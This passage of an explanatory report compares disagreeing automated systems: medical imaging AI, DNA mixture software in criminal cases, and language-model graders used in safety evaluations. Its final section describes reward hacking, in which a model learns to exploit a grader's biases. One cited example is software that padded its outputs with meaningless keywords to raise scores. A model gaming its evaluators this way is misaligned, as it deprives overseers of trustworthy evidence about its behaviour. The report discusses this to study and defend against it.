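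One tumour shows how such a difference could affect a patient. The pathologists scored it at 75%, Visiopharm's program at 60% and uPath at 45%, so the two programs' scores fell on opposite sides of the 50% cut-off. Plass and colleagues found that both programs had counted dead tumour cells as living ones, and uPath had also mistaken immune cells for tumour cells. These mistakes can't fully explain uPath's low score, because wrongly counting extra cells as positive should raise the score.

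The study is weak evidence that the certified program, uPath, was the wrong one to certify. It is small and comes from one institution, and uPath requires a pathologist to outline the tumour by hand, so a more careful outline might have improved its results. The pathologists' median is also only a stand-in for whether the drug will work, so a program can disagree with pathologists and still be useful for predicting who will benefit. In a preliminary study that Plass and colleagues cite, 51.6% of patients with a high uPath score responded to treatment, compared with 25.0% of those with a low score.

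### Breast screening and the EDITH trial

Programs that perform similarly overall can also flag different women in breast screening. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* tested four algorithms that estimate a woman's future breast cancer risk from her mammogram. In the 1% of women they scored highest, two of the algorithms identified 102 and 100 of the 1,225 future cancers, and the other two identified fewer. Many of the correctly flagged women were flagged by only one algorithm. Predicting cancer is harder than finding a tumour that is already visible, so programs that detect existing cancers may disagree less.

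It is also hard to measure which program is right in screening, because so few women have cancer. An earlier comparison, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*, ran programs from three anonymous vendors on mammograms from 739 women with breast cancer and 8,066 without. Cancer was about 17 times as common in this sample as in normal screening, which finds it in 0.5% of women, so the researchers had to simulate a much larger group to correct for the difference. Without such a correction, a disputed mammogram would look far more likely to show cancer than it is.

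The UK's EDITH trial should provide much better evidence. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public registry of clinical trials, it plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Chance decides which of three procedures a centre uses on a given day:

- Two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
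- One expert reads it first, and AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- AI reads it first and rates the likelihood of cancer. One expert then reads the low-likelihood mammograms and two read the rest.

Human experts make the final decision in every group, including when readers disagree and the case goes to arbitration. The trial will test whether either use of AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and whether it recalls no more than two extra women per 1,000 for further tests.

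The EDITH trial will use several companies' programs, but each centre gets only one, chosen at random, so no woman's mammogram goes to more than one program during screening. Towards the end of the trial, researchers plan to run the competing programs on mammograms they have already collected. This will show where the programs disagree but won't affect anyone's care.

That later comparison has an important advantage over the studies of bleeds because the researchers will follow the women for years and can learn which disputed mammograms came from women later diagnosed with cancer. The results may still be biased towards the program that a centre used. If that program flags a woman, doctors are more likely to recall her and find a cancer, while a cancer that only a competing program would have flagged may not be found until later, if at all.

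It is not clear whether the trial has begun. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, lists it as not yet recruiting, with the first enrolment planned for 1 May 2026. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), dated 19 May, is written for women already invited to screening at a participating centre, which suggests that recruitment had started or was about to. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so results are probably several years away.

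### Disagreements that nobody sees

Hospitals rarely appear to run two competing programs on the same patient. There seems to be no published count, but the studies suggest this. The Stockholm hospital used none of the three detectors in routine care during the study and now plans to introduce only Aidoc's. The researchers in Seoul used temporary demonstration versions from the companies. Both teams noted that few studies compare products on the same patients. The Ankara hospital is an exception, since it had connected both chest X-ray programs to its image archive.

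This is understandable, because a second program costs money and produces more alarms, and a hospital that has found a clearly better product may see little point in paying for a worse one.

But using only one program doesn't remove the disagreement. A hospital that buys only A may still have patients whose bleeds A would miss and Aidoc would catch. If the Stockholm hospital had bought only A, its radiologists would still have read every scan, but they wouldn't have known which 117 to 229 patients would have received a different result from Aidoc.

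## What happened when DNA analysis programs disagreed?

DNA analysis programs estimate how strongly a sample links a suspect to a crime. In criminal cases, two competing programs sometimes analyse the same evidence, and the lawyers have good reason to publicise any difference between the results. The programs' developers wrote a statistical model of how DNA behaves in the laboratory instead of training a network on labelled examples, so these are not AI in the way a bleed detector is. But laboratories validate them in a similar way, by running them on samples from known contributors, and researchers have documented their disagreements unusually well.

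### How a program interprets a DNA mixture

To make a DNA profile, a laboratory copies short stretches of DNA from about 20 places, or loci, where the length of the stretch varies between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, of each stretch, one from each parent. A machine sorts the copies by length and draws a chart with a peak for each allele. A peak's position shows which allele it represents, and its height, in relative fluorescent units (rfu), shows roughly how much of that allele there was.

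A clean sample from one person has one or two peaks at each locus. A sample from an object that several people have touched may have more, and the analyst doesn't know which peaks came from the same person. This is harder to work out when somebody left only a few cells. Some of that person's alleles may produce no visible peak, which forensic scientists call dropout. Others may produce peaks no taller than the machine's background noise, or than stutter, the small false peaks that copying produces next to real ones.

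Many laboratories therefore ignore every peak below a fixed height, the analytic threshold. This threshold determines which data go into the program, whereas a bleed detector's threshold turns its final score into a verdict. A higher analytic threshold removes more noise but also more real alleles.

The program then calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed / probability of these peaks if an unknown person contributed instead

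A ratio of 1,000 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio of 1/1,000 is equally strong evidence that the suspect did not.

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each locus, so small differences between models can multiply into large ones. Suppose one of the suspect's alleles is missing from the chart at each of three loci, and one program estimates the chance of dropout at 10% while another estimates it at 1%. The second program's ratio could then be about ten times smaller at each locus and 1,000 times smaller overall.

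The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026) lists STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix among the most widely used of these programs. STRmix comes from ESR, a New Zealand research institute, and TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. EuroForMix is open source.

### A ratio of 24 or of 1.2 million

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal case in which a man in California was accused of possessing drugs and his lawyer asked for DNA tests on the packaging. STRmix and TrueAllele both analysed the same plastic bag. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the man not being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population was used to estimate how common each allele is.

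Both results pointed away from the defendant, so this was not a split. But the difference in strength could still matter to a jury. Suppose the other evidence made it 90% likely that his DNA was on the bag. STRmix's ratio would lower that probability to about 27%, and TrueAllele's to less than 1 in 100,000.

Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, compared the two results locus by locus. The case report attributes the gap to differences in modelling, analytic thresholds and the estimated share of DNA from each contributor, and to an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. Thompson concluded that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and advised analysts to repeat analyses of low-level samples at other thresholds to see whether the result holds.

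### Two replies from developers

TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, and two colleagues responded to Thompson's report in a commentary (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024). They attributed the gap to the data that each program received. TrueAllele used 210 peaks across 21 loci, while STRmix, with an analytic threshold of 40 rfu, used 24 peaks across 14 loci.

They reran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. At 90 rfu, with 11 peaks, the ratio was only 1/3.35. At 10 rfu, with 54 peaks, it was 1/4.8 million, within TrueAllele's range. They also denied that TrueAllele's procedure was ad hoc, saying that a validation study had set its limits.

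The reruns show that the threshold accounts for most of the gap. The strongest ratio, 1 over 30.5 million, came at 20 rfu with only 38 peaks, so the reruns don't support the letter's suggestion that extra data always strengthen the result.

The other reply came from a group that included John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, agreed that the inputs differed and were not surprised that the outputs did too. They reran STRmix at 25 rfu, which added 11 faint peaks, four that matched the defendant and seven that did not. The ratio fell to about 1 in 125,000, compared with 1 in 1.7 million for TrueAllele.

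They also give STRmix's original ratio as 0.11, or about 1 in 9. The figure of 24 was probably the lower end of the plausible range, since the analyst's report contained only the lower end. Reporting the lower end normally protects a defendant, but Thompson pointed out that when the ratio is below 1, it overstates the evidence that the defendant did not contribute DNA.

Kalafut and colleagues firmly opposed changing the threshold in casework. A laboratory sets the threshold when it validates its equipment, and lowering it lets in false peaks as well as real ones. Nobody knows who contributed to a crime sample, so an analyst who tries several thresholds can't tell which of the resulting ratios is best. Combining two thresholds with two possible numbers of contributors would give four results, each with a best estimate and two bounds. The court would then have 12 numbers, and lawyers could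 pick the one that suited them.

The number of contributors can matter as much as the threshold. When Kalafut and colleagues ran STRmix at 10 rfu assuming three contributors, they got a ratio of 0.25. Perlin and colleagues got 1/4.8 million at the same threshold with two contributors, although their other settings may also have differed.

An analyst can combine such results by weighting each ratio by the probability of that number of contributors:

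overall ratio = (ratio for two × probability of two) + (ratio for three × probability of three)

At 25 rfu, the ratio was 0.000008 for two contributors and 0.05 for three. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person and expected the overall ratio to stay near 0.000008. But if the chance of a third person is even 0.1%, the overall ratio is about 0.00006, or seven times higher. STRmix's own method for uncertain numbers of contributors also produced about 0.00006. The evidence that the defendant did not contribute is still strong, but its exact strength depends on the chance of a third person, which is small and hard to estimate.

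Repeating the analysis, as Thompson advises, can't show which ratio is right, but it is still useful because it shows how much the ratio depends on the laboratory's choices. In this case, STRmix's results pointed away from the defendant at every threshold that Perlin and colleagues tried, although the strength of those results varied. A laboratory could prevent people from picking a convenient ratio by deciding in advance which runs to do and reporting all of them.

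The case never went to trial. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

### New York v. Hillary

In October 2011 somebody strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors later charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former partner of the boy's mother, with the murder. The state police laboratory ruled Hillary out as a source of all but one of the samples that it could compare with his DNA. The exception was a mixture of DNA in scrapings from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, and the laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor to it.

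Accounts of TrueAllele's results conflict. The trial judge's ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), calls them "inconclusive". *Fighting for DNA Justice* (Perlin, 2016) says they showed no statistical connection to Hillary. In a 2014 email quoted by Kalafut and colleagues, Perlin wrote that at best the loci cancelled out, giving a ratio near 1, and that most runs gave a clearly negative result. He added that the suspect could have contributed a small amount of DNA, but that the analysis did not support this. *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (Cybergenetics, 2024) claims that TrueAllele accurately excluded Hillary, which is a stronger claim than either the email or the ruling makes.

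STRmix's result supported the prosecution. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* gives a ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. Perlin lists earlier STRmix results in the case, including 10 million and 10,000, which came from different versions of the program or different choices about stutter.

Some of the confusion came from a report by the US president's science advisers. According to Kalafut and colleagues, the report misquoted a newspaper article that did not mention either program's result.

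The threshold was again in dispute. At the laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, 11 alleles in the mixture matched Hillary and none were left unexplained. Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, argued that peaks between 30 and 50 rfu could not have come from Hillary. Perlin's slides also show that, with ESR's choice of peaks, STRmix gave a ratio of 250 at 60 rfu, 15.5 million at 50 and zero at 40. A ratio of zero excludes the suspect, so lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 rfu reversed the result.

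The sample may also have been outside STRmix's validated range. The mixture was about 100 parts of the boy's DNA to one part of somebody else's according to STRmix's account, and 250 to one according to Perlin, a competitor. Perlin also says that the published validation studies had gone no further than 25 to one. If that is right, the sample was far outside the tested range on either estimate.

Judge Catena found that scientists generally accepted STRmix as reliable, but excluded its result on 26 August 2016 because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples. The judge therefore did not have to decide which program was right. Buckleton, who ran the analysis, had taken some of the settings from other laboratories. The state police laboratory had no figure for the rate at which stray alleles appear in a sample, so Buckleton set that rate to zero. The judge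 noted that any higher rate would have helped the defendant. Buckleton called this approach "next best practice" and acknowledged that validation in the laboratory itself was best practice.

The judge also excluded a simpler statistic of 39 million because Buckleton had testified that it was unfair to Hillary. On 8 September, in *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA*, the judge refused to reconsider. The judge acquitted Hillary on 28 September, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

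### Tests with known contributors

Neither case can show which program was more accurate, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the samples. Researchers have therefore compared programs on mixtures that laboratories made from known people's DNA.

In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran STRmix and EuroForMix on 428 DNA mixtures, each from two, three or four people. Both programs received the same peaks, the correct number of contributors and the same allele frequencies. The team made 1,257 comparisons between mixtures and true contributors, and 1,257 between mixtures and non-contributors.

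The two programs separated contributors from non-contributors about equally well, and the small differences were not statistically significant. They still gave different answers about individual people. The table shows how often each program wrongly gave a non-contributor a ratio above 1. It also shows how often the two programs' ratios fell into the same category on a verbal scale for courts, which runs from "uninformative" to "very strong support".

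| People in the mixture | Non-contributors above 1, STRmix | Non-contributors above 1, EuroForMix | Same category, contributors | Same category, non-contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 of 308 | 6 of 308 | 96% | 81% |
| Three | 2 of 441 | 41 of 441 | 89% | 27% |
| Four | 14 of 508 | 162 of 508 | 87% | 8% |

If we count any ratio above 1 as a positive verdict, the programs must have disagreed on at least 29% of the non-contributors in four-person mixtures. For true contributors, STRmix gave a ratio below 1 in 26 comparisons and EuroForMix in 6, so the programs disagreed on at most 32 of 1,257 comparisons, or 2.5%.

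In these totals, EuroForMix alone gave a ratio above 1 for 192 to 209 non-contributors but only 20 to 26 contributors. A split in that direction was therefore evidence that the person had not contributed, by a factor of about 7 to 10. Most of the ratios above 1 for non-contributors were weak, though. The highest was 167 for EuroForMix and 587 for STRmix, and a court would normally hear much larger numbers.

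For true contributors, the two ratios differed by a factor of 1,000 or more in about 4% of comparisons. Most of these involved people who had contributed a small share of the DNA, especially when there was little DNA or it had degraded. In one mixture, the minor contributor had left 15 picograms, or two to three cells' worth. EuroForMix's ratio was about 200 billion and STRmix's was about 4,000, a difference largely due to one allele having dropped out.

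Some disagreements had simple causes. STRmix gave two true contributors a ratio of zero because it multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so a zero at one locus makes the overall ratio zero. When the team ran the program for longer, both ratios rose above 10¹⁹. The zeros in Perlin's slides on the Hillary case therefore don't rule Hillary out as a contributor.

In another comparison, STRmix's ratio for a true contributor was about 1/20 and EuroForMix's was about 12,000. The team found and removed two false peaks in the data, and both ratios then favoured the true answer.

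When both programs are given identical inputs, one may receive peaks that it cannot handle. This version of EuroForMix could model only one kind of stutter, and it sometimes treated other kinds as real alleles. In *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix*, Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023) criticise the study for giving EuroForMix stutter it could not model, and for using a filter that removed peaks both programs needed. They acknowledge, however, that these faults mostly created outliers and do not explain the main difference between the programs.

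### Why the programs differed on non-contributors

Buckleton and colleagues, who include developers of STRmix, trace that difference to how each program estimates unknown quantities, such as how much peak heights vary by chance. EuroForMix usually estimates them twice, once assuming the suspect contributed DNA and once assuming the suspect didn't. If the suspect is a poor match for the peaks, the first estimate of chance variation can rise until the mismatch looks ordinary. In some comparisons with people who hadn't contributed, the first estimate was more than three times the second. STRmix averages over many possible values and uses past laboratory data to keep them realistic.

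A sample from an exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran for laboratories illustrates the problem. The exercise's designers chose four people who shared so many alleles that the mixture of their DNA looked as if it came from three, then invented a non-contributor by combining alleles from the real contributors. EuroForMix gave a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favour of this fictitious person being a contributor, while STRmix gave one of more than a billion against.

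The programs truly disagreed here, and by a very large amount, although few real samples would be so misleading. A third program agreed with STRmix, but that adds little support because it uses nearly the same model as STRmix.

*A comparison of likelihood ratios obtained from EuroForMix and STRmix* (Cheng, Bleka and colleagues, 2021) is a joint study by developers of both programs. For clean samples from one person, the programs' ratios agreed to at least two significant figures once the team had set both to treat rare alleles the same way. For 129 mixtures, leaving out those with rare alleles, the two programs' ratios for true contributors were within a factor of 100 of each other in 84% of comparisons.

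The team investigated one mixture for which EuroForMix's ratio was 10,000 times higher than STRmix's. When they stopped using past data to limit STRmix's estimate of peak variation, the gap almost disappeared. They concluded that the difference came from a judgment about whether casework samples will resemble validation samples.

The comparison also exposed a programming error. For one four-person mixture, EuroForMix's ratio was about 1/56 and STRmix's was above 10¹⁹. The team found a mistake in EuroForMix's code for stutter that ordinary validation had not caught and that affected 13 of the mixtures.

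But the two programs could also be wrong together. In two of the roughly 32,000 comparisons that Cheng and colleagues made with non-contributors, both programs strongly supported the wrong answer, with ratios between about 280,000 and 940,000. A non-contributor should get a ratio of 280,000 or more at most once in 280,000 comparisons, so even one such result in 32,000 would be surprising. The team had turned off the usual allowance for shared ancestry, and doing so tends to raise the ratios. Even so, a second program would have falsely confirmed the first in both comparisons.

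### Guidance on low-level samples and second programs

The main American guidelines come from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM). In the passage Catena quotes, the group advises laboratories to test complex mixtures and low-level contributors thoroughly during their own validation, partly to identify samples that may be unsuitable for computer analysis. A laboratory that follows this advice should know before a case arrives whether a 100 to one mixture is within its validated range.

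In a 2021 draft review, which Buckleton and colleagues quote, NIST warned against assuming that differences between experts' ratios will be too small to affect a case. It suggested that courts would benefit from comparing results from several systems and experts. NIST published the final review in December 2024, after receiving 63 sets of comments on the draft.

Laboratories have not widely embraced the idea of running every sample through two programs. Riman and colleagues recommend a second program as an extra check, especially for low-level samples and minor contributors. Cheng and colleagues think doing this for every sample would be too much work, and prefer using comparison studies to find the kinds of sample on which programs tend to differ.

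These positions are compatible. A laboratory could use the second program only for small amounts of DNA, degraded samples and minor contributors, where it is most likely to reveal a bad input or a fault in the software.

A second program still can't show which ratio is correct. Kalafut and colleagues borrow a comparison with two weather forecasters who disagree. The disagreement alone doesn't help anyone predict the weather, but knowing that one forecaster was right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50% would help. The equivalent for DNA programs is to check their calibration on known samples, for instance by testing whether ratios of about 1,000 occur 1,000 times as often for contributors as for non-contributors.

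Some countries handle the uncertainty by limiting the ratios their laboratories report. In the United Kingdom, laboratories report no ratio above a billion, according to Cheng and colleagues, so a trillion from one program and a quadrillion from another lead to the same evidence in court. The limit doesn't help with low-level samples, where the ratios are usually smaller.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute doesn't report likelihood ratios below 10,000, because lower ratios depend more heavily on the model. German experts recommend calling any ratio below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs gave ratios that differed by a factor of 10,000 on the same samples.

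STRmix's result in the Hillary case would have been inconclusive under the German rule, as would the false results on which both programs agreed in Cheng and colleagues' study. But EuroForMix's ratio for the fictitious contributor was above a million, so it would not have been inconclusive under the rule.

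## What happens when AI graders of other models disagree?

Forensic laboratories can test a DNA program on mixtures from people they chose themselves. A chatbot's replies are harder to check against known answers, because whether a reply is harmful, evasive or flattering is a matter of judgment. People can make that judgment, but one evaluation may involve tens of thousands of replies, so developers often use another language model to grade them.

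### How one model grades another

The grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge", receives the user's request, the model's reply and a rubric (a written set of criteria). It returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used graders to test whether 16 language models would help researchers cheat. Under its rubric, the grader should answer "compliance" if a reply meaningfully assisted misconduct and "refusal" if it declined and gave no useful guidance.

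To validate a grader, evaluators ask people to label a sample of the replies it graded, without seeing its verdicts, then count how often the labels match. People also disagree with each other, so evaluators commonly aim for the grader to agree with people about as often as people agree with one another.

The grades can affect which models reach the public. A grader that is too lenient can pass a harmful model, while a developer may spend months fixing a nonexistent fault if the grader is too strict. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it described the model as its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, where it scored better than three other Anthropic models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that gathers evidence for the EU AI Act's code of practice and uses two language models as graders. One of the graders refused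 to score 12 of the sampled replies.

### Repeating one grader and comparing two

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two replies to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, a grader gave its most common verdict on a question 86% of the time. But the two graders' most common verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%).

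Taking the most common of 50 verdicts removes most of the variation between runs, so the seven disagreements mainly reflect consistent differences between the graders. In three of them, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie and GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which suggests that they have different thresholds for declaring a tie. With only 29 questions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

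Verdicts also varied between runs much more on some questions than on others. On 14 of the questions, only 3% of verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 24% on the other 15. Yagubyan deliberately paired good replies, which the graders scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so graders should be more consistent when one reply is clearly worse.

Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict helps. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, though the hardest questions needed more than 50. But the majority verdict may still be wrong, and it can depend on how the instructions are worded. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests.

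### What makes some grading easier

The two graders in *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 replies. Three people labelled about 1,000 of the replies, and the graders matched the majority human label 90.8% and 91.5% of the time. These graders are newer and more capable than Yagubyan's. Their task was also easier, because they decided whether a reply helped or refused, while Yagubyan's graders had to pick the better of two good replies.

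How hard that decision was depended on the request:

| What the user asked for | Graders agreed | All three people agreed | GPT-5.5 matched people | Claude Opus 4.7 matched people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on openly improper conduct | 96.3% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| Openly improper work | 96.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Advice, with the aim disguised | 92.4% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Improper work, with the aim disguised | 96.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
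| Legitimate help | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

People and graders both found replies to requests for advice harder to label. In one scenario, a researcher whose experiment stopped early asks how to write it up so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the story. Advice on that can be honest or misleading, and the grader has to decide which. In another version, the researcher asks for the missing final row of the results table, so the grader mostly needs to check whether the reply made up the numbers.

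The table also shows how often the graders can agree on a wrong verdict. On disguised requests for advice, they disagreed on about 8% of replies, but each differed from the human majority on about 23%. When only two verdicts are possible, exactly one grader is wrong in every disagreement. If the audited replies are typical, both graders were therefore wrong on about 19% of these replies, more than twice as many as they disagreed on.

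Graders can also disagree because they apply different numerical thresholds. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Its two graders agreed on 97.6% of runs in one family of tasks, but on only 86.4% of runs where there was no real pattern to find, because they had different standards for what counted as noise.

### Graders that agree with each other more than with people

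In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI graders then scored, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly the model had covered each step of the legal argument. The AI graders agreed with each other more than the students did (0.41 compared with 0.09 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa), but each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

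The students were more consistent than the 0.09 suggests. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, although nearly all were near the top of the scale, where chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The narrow range also makes the graders look worse. If the 0.09 is accurate, even ideal scores would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three such students, so the graders' 0.33 is better than it looks. The students and the graders also ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study is good evidence that agreement among graders doesn't establish their accuracy, but weaker evidence of how inaccurate these graders were.

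A larger comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found the same pattern. It tested five graders on 5,003 judgments that people had already made about essays, dialogues and other texts. Three graders were ordinary language models. The other two, Jev and Decider, return only a probability for each permitted answer, without reasons, so one might expect them to make different mistakes from the language models.

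The graders mostly agreed. On all seven datasets with graded scales, they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers and checked what the three language models had answered. The models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated to Jev's. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

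Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, since most of Jev's were on items where the human raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written rubric left out. On essays by English learners, the human raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4% there. Decider came close to the human raters' accuracy on those essays, so at least one grader could avoid the shared mistake.

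### How the choice of grader changes the result

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety evaluation of how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or offering themselves as a replacement for human company. It reports results from three graders. All three scored the same replies, so any difference in the violation rates comes from the graders.

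| Model tested | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18.9% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.0% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.2% | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

If a company released only models that violated fewer than 30% of the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass under two graders and fail badly under GPT-5.4. Rankings were much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two graders. Some models still changed places, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did better than GPT-4o under two graders and slightly worse under GPT-5.4.

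Human labels give some reason to trust GPT-5.4 less here. On 180 replies, it matched the annotators 72% of the time, compared with 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. The annotators matched each other 87% of the time. But Huang and colleagues had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts fitted their own reading, which may have put the other graders at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 may also favour models from its own family, because its grades for Claude Opus models still differed from GPT-5.4's by about four points after the team allowed for other differences.

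Grader choice can matter more when violations are rare. In *MUSE* (2026), two models graded the same 190 replies to attempts to get harmful help. GPT-4o rated 12.1% as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 rated 4.7%. The team chose GPT-5.2, partly because it was more conservative, but a grader that finds less compliance makes the tested models look safer.

Changing a grader's instructions can change its results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a grader with twelve versions of the instructions. The share of replies Claude labeled harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. The ranking of the six tested models changed less, with about one pair swapping places between two versions on average.

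### When a model learns to please its graders

So far the graders have scored a fixed set of replies. Developers also use graders to choose which replies to train a model on, or to reward the model during training, so the graders' mistakes affect what it learns.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and the developer keeps only those that two graders both approve. Each grader wrongly approves 20 of the harmful replies. If their errors are unrelated, about two harmful replies get through, but if they share half of their errors, ten do, and a model trained on the kept replies learns from those ten as good examples. Checking the kept replies for disagreement wouldn't reveal the harmful ones, because both graders approved them all.

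*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

Unlike random noise, a grader's bias consistently favours certain kinds of reply, so a model can raise its score by learning what the grader overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that revised a prompt to get better grades from a grader that gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The software wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords, and the scores rose although the added text meant nothing.

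A panel of graders helps if its members have different biases. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculated how much protection a panel gives when a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest average score. When graders share errors, the panel is worth fewer independent votes than it has members. If the graders' errors are equally variable, the variance of the panel's average error is one grader's error variance divided by the number of independent votes the panel is worth.

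If the errors follow a bell curve and average zero across all K replies, the winning reply's score will exceed its true quality by an average of at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the errors.

For example, suppose five graders score on a ten-point scale, each with a typical error of one point. If their errors are unrelated, the upper limit on the overstatement is about 1.0 point for the best of 10 replies and 1.7 for the best of 1,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limits rise to 1.7 and 2.9, so a panel with correlated errors has the same limit with 10 replies as a panel with unrelated errors has with 1,000. The real overstatement may be much smaller.

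Afrin and Shihab also proved that the graders' scores alone cannot reveal their shared error. If all five give a reply 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five overrated it. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as human labels or a program that can check the answer exactly. Using one stronger language model as the standard is risky, because its mistakes look just like errors shared by the whole panel.

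Developers can make this kind of exploitation harder. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that drops a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never trains against the same rubric twice. Developers should still test the finished model with graders that weren't used to train it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains under a model's own grading did not always carry over to stronger evaluators.

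### Checking a sample by hand

The main safeguard in use is a human audit. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, which include much of safety evaluation.

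Audits can find problems that a grader's overall agreement rate hides. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday tasks, the grader matched human labels on 89.9% of 278 decisions. On the safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. Seventeen fails is a small sample, but the result is a reason to have a person read such fails before rejecting a model over them.

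An audit needs a random sample of agreements as well as the splits. A person's time is probably most useful on the splits, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) supports giving them priority. Its grader judged each reply five times, and where those judgments split, its verdict matched a human annotator's no more often than chance would predict. But the annotator also rejected 17 of 80 unanimous verdicts. In *BAITBENCH*, people checked 23 verdicts that both graders agreed on and rejected 5, although the team had picked mostly difficult cases.

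The audit sample must also be separate from the cases used to adjust the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a grader tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

Evaluators can't assume that a correction from another audit will apply to their own grader, because graders err in different directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they overstated how often attacks on models succeeded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator found more successful attacks than the grader did. Human labels also have limits. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, but the clinicians agreed with each other only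 moderately.

### Reporting each grader and rewriting the rubric

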